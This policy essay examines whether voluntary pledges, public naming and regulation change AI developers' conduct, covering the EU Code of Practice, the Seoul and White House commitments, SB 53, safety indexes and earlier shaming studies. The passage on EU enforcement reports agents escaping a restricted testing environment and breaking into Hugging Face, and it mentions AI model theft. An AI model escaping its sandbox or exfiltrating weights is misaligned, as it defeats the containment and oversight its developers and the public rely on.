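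So Meta may have to measure itself against a code it refused to sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU similarly concludes from these formal requests that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

The list therefore puts both reputational and legal pressure on companies. Not signing can embarrass a company in front of customers and journalists, but it also affects how closely the regulator examines the company. A company might sign mainly to save its lawyers some work, with little concern for public opinion. The Code's success in attracting signatures is therefore weak evidence that a list without a law behind it would attract as many.

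### The Commission begins to enforce

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission still describes these as its first choice. If they are not enough, it can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine or have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This escalation from dialogue to formal measures closely resembles an enforcement pyramid.

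On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after its release. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) notes that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

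Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients but told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers it was already in close contact with. Five companies, including Meta, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta has faced the extra scrutiny that the Commission said might follow refusal.

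OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code and have attracted most of the Commission's public attention. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More incidents came to light in the following weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was publicly criticising the companies on behalf of a body that can also act against them.

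The Commission has moved more slowly since. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies, and that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

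In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, such as how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow these questions with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The groups also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

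Signing has not shielded either company from questions. It is too early to say whether the Code makes those questions more effective, but the regulator can fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, whereas a company that misleads a journalist or a scorecard researcher usually faces no penalty.

### Promises to the White House

The White House had relied on promises with no such penalty. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

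In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, using the wording of the original document. A company got a point if its own public material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the criterion. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

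The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its existing business better.

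Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The article gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the scores it reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria, Google and Amazon can have met only one each, and the others met none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because the companies promised to protect their weights but not to publish how. Some secrecy about security is also reasonable, although each of the three criteria was met by at least one company without obvious harm.

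High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92.2%, but half the companies got their points automatically because they made no models of that kind. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also serve partly as advertising. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

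The scores mainly measure disclosure, and they have no baseline from before July 2023, so they cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment. They also want commitments to state what would count as proof. Without those details, a commitment such as "empowering trust and safety teams" is open to many interpretations.

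### Seoul and two disputed promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed to be open about how they were doing this, except for sensitive information, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve companies have published one.

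On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Journalists and AI policy researchers soon asked where the report was. In early April, a Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, but critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. The company added more detail later that month.

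The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, then organised an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, which TIME reported on 29 August. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to define "deployment" and to publish future safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

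The parliamentarians had the better argument about the spirit of the promise. The public used the model for three weeks before they could read even a short account of its testing, and calling it experimental did not reduce the risk. But the Seoul text set no deadline for reporting test results, so Google could deny a breach. The letter came more than four months after the model card, so it cannot have prompted the card's publication. The earlier criticism may have prompted it, although Google had already said that it planned to publish.

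xAI had a deadline. On 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, it published an eight-page draft of a safety framework. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI said it would release an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the date had passed, and TechCrunch picked up the story. xAI made no announcement about the delay. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The framework finally appeared on 20 August, more than three months late, as did a model card for Grok 4.

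Criticism may explain the timing, but so may the EU Code. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires a framework, about three weeks earlier. The company gave no public explanation that would settle the matter. The deadline did make the failure undeniable, because people could check whether the promised document existed on 10 May without having to argue about what counted as deployment.

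### Does a signature indicate good conduct?

As a rough test, this table compares each company's overall score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index with what it has signed and whether it has published a safety framework.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.28 |
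| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | Signed (as Google) | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Signed | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not signed | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | 0.33 |

The four companies that signed the whole Code average 1.82, and the four that signed none of it average 0.89. This gap is weak support for the list, because Mistral signed everything and came last, while Meta refused the Code and came fourth, with four times Mistral's score and twice xAI's. The signatories' higher average comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were already publishing more about safety than most competitors before the Code existed. The comparison also slightly favours signatories, because the Index takes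 account of whether a company has signed the Code.

Nine companies are too few for any firm conclusion, and the Index measures disclosure as well as conduct. Even so, the Commission's list gives a customer little reason to choose Mistral over Meta. It shows which companies have accepted the Code, but finding out which ones follow it would take an inspection.

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework by the February 2025 deadline. Neither did Z.ai, which signed under its former name, Zhipu AI. Neither company has faced anything like the parliamentary letter to Google, although Google did publish a framework. Critics tend to pursue the most prominent developers, so a smaller company can break a clearer promise with fewer consequences.

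### California gives a promise legal force

California went beyond voluntary promises with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can bring a case, seeking a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

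A company that ignored its framework under the Seoul commitments risked bad publicity, but in California doing so can be unlawful, even though the company wrote the framework itself. Critics who find a broken promise can now report it to the attorney general as well as to the press. The law also covers models used only inside the company, where outsiders would normally have little idea that anything had gone wrong.

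The fine is small for the companies concerned. SB 53's framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, while fines under the AI Act can reach 3% or more. A court finding that a company broke a safety promise might harm it more than the fine.

A bigger difficulty is proving that a developer has broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear, and the frameworks add to the uncertainty. Most use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. All twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that a company skipped a test it had promised to run by a certain date, but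 would struggle to show that it failed to act "as appropriate".

SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is safer to publish than a precise one. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as several leading ones have done to weaken their pause commitments. The law allows a developer to lower its standards this way, but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

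## Whether firms change after being named

Either criticism or the EU Code may have prompted xAI's overdue safety framework. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers need to estimate what a firm would have done without it. The best attempts come from outside AI, where a regulator or rating agency has named some firms but not other, similar ones.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

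The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines those that break safety rules. In 2009 it adopted a common policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Local newspapers and trade publications often ran the story. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study the effect of the publicity.

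A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but the first is more likely to end up in the newspaper. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so managers could not aim to stay just below it. Johnson therefore used a regression discontinuity design, treating which side of the cutoff a facility fell on as close to random. He then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the facility.

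Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near facilities just above the cutoff than near those just below it. OSHA did not apply its rule consistently, however, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an actual press release, Johnson divided the first figure by the second:

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

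This is a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 near facilities below the cutoff. Among all workplaces in the sector within 50 kilometres, the estimated fall was about 30%. For comparison, the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, cites earlier research in which an ordinary inspection reduced later violations at the same facility by 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release.

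These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the 1.7 is 0.64, so the 95% range runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from just under a fifth of the average to more than all of it. The 210 also depends on the number of neighbours counted. In an earlier version that counted only inspected workplaces within 5 kilometres, Johnson (2017) put the number at "at least 40". The direction of the effect is much better supported. When he repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, the effect disappeared, and before 2009 it appeared only in the regions that already used the $40,000 rule.

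Workplaces in other sectors did not respond, however close they were, and neither did workplaces in areas with weak unions. Where unions were relatively strong, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres. Where unions were weaker, the estimate was almost exactly zero. Johnson concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. This fits Karpoff's finding that firms suffer most when they harm their counterparties, but adds that the counterparties need enough bargaining power to act.

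Johnson's study is stronger evidence that naming a firm deters its neighbours than that it reforms the firm itself. Johnson found 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections of facilities just above the cutoff. But when he excluded inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, only 254 inspections remained, and the difference shrank to 0.64 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.39).

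The study at least measures conduct, because an inspector visited each workplace and counted the hazards. Facilities on both sides of the cutoff had received large fines, so the fines cannot explain the difference between them. But the press releases all reported a government inspector's findings, and a critic without that authority may not get the same response.

### Bad grades from a rating agency

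Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings, which resemble a scorecard and help investors choose responsible companies and avoid irresponsible ones. The rating agency, KLD, had expanded its coverage, so many firms received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Firms with poor first ratings later improved their environmental performance more than firms with better ratings or none. Most of the difference came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that had low-cost ways to improve.

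KLD's expansion explains why a firm was rated when it was, but not why its rating was bad. A firm that polluted unusually heavily one year might earn a poor grade and then return to normal regardless of the grade. Comparing it with unrated firms reduces this problem only if those firms polluted about as much to begin with. The design is therefore weaker than Johnson's, although it follows the named firms themselves.

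Good grades may lead firms to behave worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) examined KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, and found that firms rated favourably went on to perform worse. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* describes a study by Sharkey and Bromley of firms that KLD added between 2001 and 2004, which found that firms responded to being rated regardless of their grade. The two results are hard to reconcile, though they cover different periods. If the first result holds more generally, a scorecard could put pressure on the lowest-rated companies while letting the leader relax.

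### Facial analysis, 2017–2018

The clearest before-and-after evidence on AI products is old. In May 2017 the Gender Shades project tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is called Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs were of members of parliament, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of women and men and of lighter and darker faces. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

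The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Each company had released a new version within seven months of the private warning, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the difference between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

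| | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Days to new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original study had not named. On darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%, both higher than any named company's by then. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so the gap does not prove that naming worked. They may have improved as fast as the others from a worse start, or not at all. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.66% and 6.60%, were lower than IBM's and Face++'s had been a year earlier. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to the original study.

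Even so, the named companies probably did react to Gender Shades. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and routine progress is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points in little more than a year. The companies also had little to lose by giving in. Their overall error fell by about 6 to 8 points along with the gap, so the fix made the product better for paying customers too.

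The retest also showed that IBM's announcement had misleadingly suggested the problem was almost solved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only cases where its program was at least 99% confident.

Companies can also fix the narrow problem that critics measured and leave related problems alone. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's attempt to collect more varied training data caused a new problem, because it used people's Flickr photographs without asking them.

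### What developers disclose

The data available over time on today's large developers mostly track what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies up to 100 points for making information public, such as how much energy they used to train a model or which outsiders tested it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed how they measured transparency each time, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in what companies disclosed.

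In 2023, researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise in scores to these reports, in which companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. This was a real gain in public knowledge, but it is no evidence that companies treated their data workers better or used less energy. Some points came simply from a company writing down what it already did.

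The 2025 edition was harder to score well on. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. They stopped giving credit for vague answers, such as saying that a language model can generate text. Only seven companies submitted reports, so the team compiled the other six itself. The team also added companies that disclosed very little. Without xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, the average would have been about 45.5.

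The mix of companies therefore explains only part of the fall. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may account for some of its drop, but Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost far less. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their drops need another explanation. The new indicators probably lowered their scores, though IBM scored 95 on the same indicators, the highest score in the Index's history. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model.

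Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to earn a high one. This is a plausible interpretation, but it is based on only five scores. The companies could also have scored similarly because they withhold the same information, especially about training data. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for documentation. If so, their customers may have done more to increase transparency than the ranking did.

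Companies do respond to the researchers directly. After receiving their provisional scores, they corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average final score was almost ten points higher as a result. This pressure takes little effort and produces results within weeks, but it works only on companies that engage. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part in 2025, and the Index did not score them.

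### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index, which also grades conduct, has now assessed five large developers four times.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
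| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

The five firms' average score rose from 1.28 to 1.76 between the first two editions and has barely changed since; it was 1.78 in July 2026. The early rise is hard to interpret because the Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between those editions and changed some of the reviewers. Meta has improved in every edition, although from a very low start. xAI's score has fallen by nearly half since July 2025, so repeated bad grades have not been enough to make it improve.

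More companies have answered the Institute's survey over time, though answering a questionnaire is a small concession. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight that December, and five of nine in July 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering during that time, and Meta joined in 2026, but xAI stopped.

The best-documented response to bad publicity at an AI developer came before the first Index. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised within days, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. It published its whistleblowing policy that October. The link to the reporting is unusually clear because OpenAI apologised and reversed course so quickly. The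 people affected were OpenAI's own current and former staff, whom it could not easily risk alienating, and the concession did not delay any product.

### Promises to pause

Pause commitments are much more expensive to keep, and here the movement has been in the other direction, as the Index reviewers complained.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, raised the possibility of putting a model on hold if it reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. Since February 2025 the company has said its use of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

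Anthropic's change was the most striking because its promise had been the clearest. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still allows for a delay if the company believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

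Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops alone, less careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promising to stop unilaterally no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

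The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a commitment to pause only matters when keeping it would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a different worry in the same TIME article: without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave its reasons, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and quietly ignoring it.

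After the change, Anthropic's overall score in the Index fell only from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026, and the company stayed in first place. Existential safety is only a sixth of the score, so a company can give up a central promise and make up the lost points in other categories.

In return, Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress against it. Critics can easily check whether a report appears on time, but they can no longer hold Anthropic to a plain promise to stop.
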